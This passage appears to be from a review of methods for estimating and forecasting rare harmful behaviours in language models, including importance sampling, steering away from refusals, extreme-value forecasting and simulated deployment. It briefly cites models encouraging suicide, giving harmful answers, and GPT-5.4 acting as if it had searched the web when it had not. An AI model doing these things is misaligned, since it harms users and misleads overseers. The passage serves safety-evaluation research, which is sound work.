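Most of the bad results came from the tasks with the rarest behaviors, where these methods found too few hits to learn from. Eight of the 21 tasks have base probabilities below one in 10,000. Few of the failed runs succeeded even with the threshold lowered to 1%, because most of the samplers that still failed had produced no hits in 1,024 responses. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has the same problem.

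### Larger models and longer responses

The developers repeated a few tests on two much larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using only prompts and steering because training would have been expensive. The divergences were high on these models too. Steering did better than the fixed instructions on the Gemma model, but both features tested on it were ones that steering had always succeeded with on the small model.

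They also tested two behaviors that no text search can detect: encouraging a user to commit suicide, and falsely claiming to have a physical body. Two language models judged full responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and a response counted as a hit only if both agreed. The base probabilities were $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$, higher than in many of the main tasks, but every method did worse. Directly instructing the model to encourage suicide never reached a 10% hit rate. Fine-tuning used 3.4 million draws and passed the threshold only after the model had overfitted to its training examples.

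KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so it depends partly on length. A difference of half a nat per token comes to 25 nats over 50 tokens and 1,000 nats over 2,000. The total includes differences in wording that a reader might not care about, so the benchmark's developers call KL a coarse measure and note that samples with equally high divergence can differ in usefulness. They also say that their simple features cannot represent all behaviors, and that a method that does poorly on the benchmark may still work well for a particular behavior.

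The methods also received only hit-or-miss labels. The developers consider this realistic, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not, but it excludes methods that learn from a graded signal. Yang and colleagues used such a signal to adjust a model's weights so that rare events became more common. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, estimating the probability this way was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training compute.

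They argue that the signal may include false alarms but must not miss any important kind of hit. In the data-deletion example, a signal that rewards any delete command would cover both kinds of failure. One that rewards only openly destructive commands would miss the more common kind, and further training would make the omission worse.

### Estimating a probability without counting hits

Typical hits matter most for estimating $p$ itself. With importance sampling, the estimate is the average weight of draws from a changed model $q$, where a hit's weight is its base probability divided by its probability under $q$ and a miss counts as zero. If a share $r$ of the draws from $q$ are hits, the squared relative error of the estimate from $N$ draws is on average

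$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(\pi_B \,\|\, q_B)}{r}\right].$$

The first term reflects how rare hits are under $q$. The second uses the chi-squared divergence to measure how much the relative proportions of different hits under $q$ differ from those under the base model. This divergence is the average of $\pi_B/q_B$ over the base model's hits, minus one.

For a one-in-a-million behavior, plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate $p$ to within 10%. A changed model that shows the behavior 10% of the time, with the hits in their natural proportions, needs 900 draws. The tester's prompt in the data-deletion example raises the hit rate to 50% but would still need about 90 million draws, because it almost never produces the mistaken cleanups that make up most of $p$.

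A small sample would not reveal the problem. Among 1,000 draws with the new prompt, about 500 would be destructive commands with nearly equal weights. The estimate would be $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the true value, with a narrow margin of error. Yang and colleagues warn that the hits a changed model produces too rarely have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear in a sample.

On the benchmark, with 960 draws per estimate, the better prompt-based samplers' estimates of $p$ were off by 3 to 4.5 nats on average, a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at the largest budget reduced this to a factor of about four. Samplers that needed more than 960 draws for an accurate estimate mostly underestimated $p$, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

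Angell, Singhal and colleagues had more success with harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They first showed that harmful answers are often rare rather than absent. Five safety-trained models answered each of 313 harmful questions once by always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 times by sampling tokens at random.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, most likely tokens | Questions with at least one in 10,000 samples |
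|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then steered each model away from refusing and blended it with the original to keep its answers typical. Importance sampling from this mixture gave the 10- to 20-fold saving mentioned earlier, and could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. Some of their estimates go as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but the 10,000 plain samples they checked against are too few to confirm values that low. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the judge that labels answers as harmful can be wrong.

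Splitting doesn't change the model, but its accuracy also varies. Liu and colleagues tried it in one story-continuation test with an event probability of about $9 \times 10^{-5}$. The average estimate was off by 11% when they used one set of internal activations to sort partial stories, and by 45% when they used another. In the same test, sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists was off by 70%.

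### Estimating an event nobody has seen

All of these methods have to produce hits. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) examined whether this is always necessary. They studied very small models that receive random input and always output the most likely next token, and estimated how often the output would be a particular token. They obtained the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, from 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

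Two of the methods use importance sampling. One favors input tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other changes an input one token at a time in a random walk toward inputs with high scores, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations and do not require the target output to appear in any sample. The simpler one records how far the target's score falls below the highest score and fits a bell curve to these gaps. The other splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target even if no real one did.

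On the largest of the three models, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about five, the simpler importance sampling by seven or eight, recombining activations by about nine, and the bell curve by 12. Even the best method gave only a rough estimate of the probability, though it was better than always guessing the same well-chosen number, which would have been off by a factor of 14.

These figures also make the methods look better than they are. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to known probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu object that these probabilities are not available in real applications. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets because it finds no input that produces them. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability because the two parts are not independent. Parulekar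 and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether a missed danger or a false alarm does more harm.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because finding a hit can be much harder than estimating how often hits occur. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. No practical search can find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives a good estimate of that code's probability. No comparable shortcut exists yet for long responses from large models.

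### Rare behaviors in deployment

Developers need these estimates because users draw far more samples than testers do. Suppose a model fails seriously with probability $10^{-7}$ per query. A tester who runs a million queries has a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure at all. After release, a billion queries produce $10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 100$ failures on average. Large chat services receive billions of queries a day, so users would see the failure within hours.

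The chance of catching the failure in testing also depends on how the tester spreads draws across prompts. Suppose the average failure rate of $10^{-7}$ comes from one prompt in 100,000 that triggers the failure 1% of the time, while all others are safe. A tester who draws 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous prompt. A tester who draws one response to each of a million prompts uses the same number of draws and has a 9.5% chance of finding a failure.

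Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each harmful question in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with one rephrasing. Real prompts differ at least this much, so an accurate estimate for a single prompt is of little use for predicting how a model will behave in general use.

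Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that testing has not yet shown. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to elicit the behavior, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

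$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C n^{-c},$$

and fit $C$ and $c$ to the ten most dangerous test prompts. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century.

Suppose one prompt in 100 elicits the behavior with a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 with at least $10^{-4}$. Using ten times as many prompts therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern holds for two more tenfold increases, the exponent shrinks to −2.7 and then −1.8, so the prompt most likely to elicit the behavior among 100,000 should do so about once in 60 draws. A few draws from each test prompt would probably not have revealed the behavior.

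Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with prompts that asked for instructions on making dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. Applying the method to all harmful answers requires repeated sampling or importance sampling for each prompt, with the errors already described.

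The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion user queries would require extrapolating over six. They also assume that users will write the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

OpenAI has tried to make the test prompts more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This happened in 35.2 of every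 100,000 replies, compared with a predicted 1.7. The error arose mainly because the test setup differed from the live service.

These behaviors were common enough to count. The study set its detection threshold for new kinds of misbehavior at about 0.003%, which is 300 times the failure rate in the example above. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. As with the changed prompt in the data-deletion example, the correction works only if the sample includes the situations where the failure usually occurs. When a new model can use tools that its predecessors lacked, the old conversations may contain no such situations.
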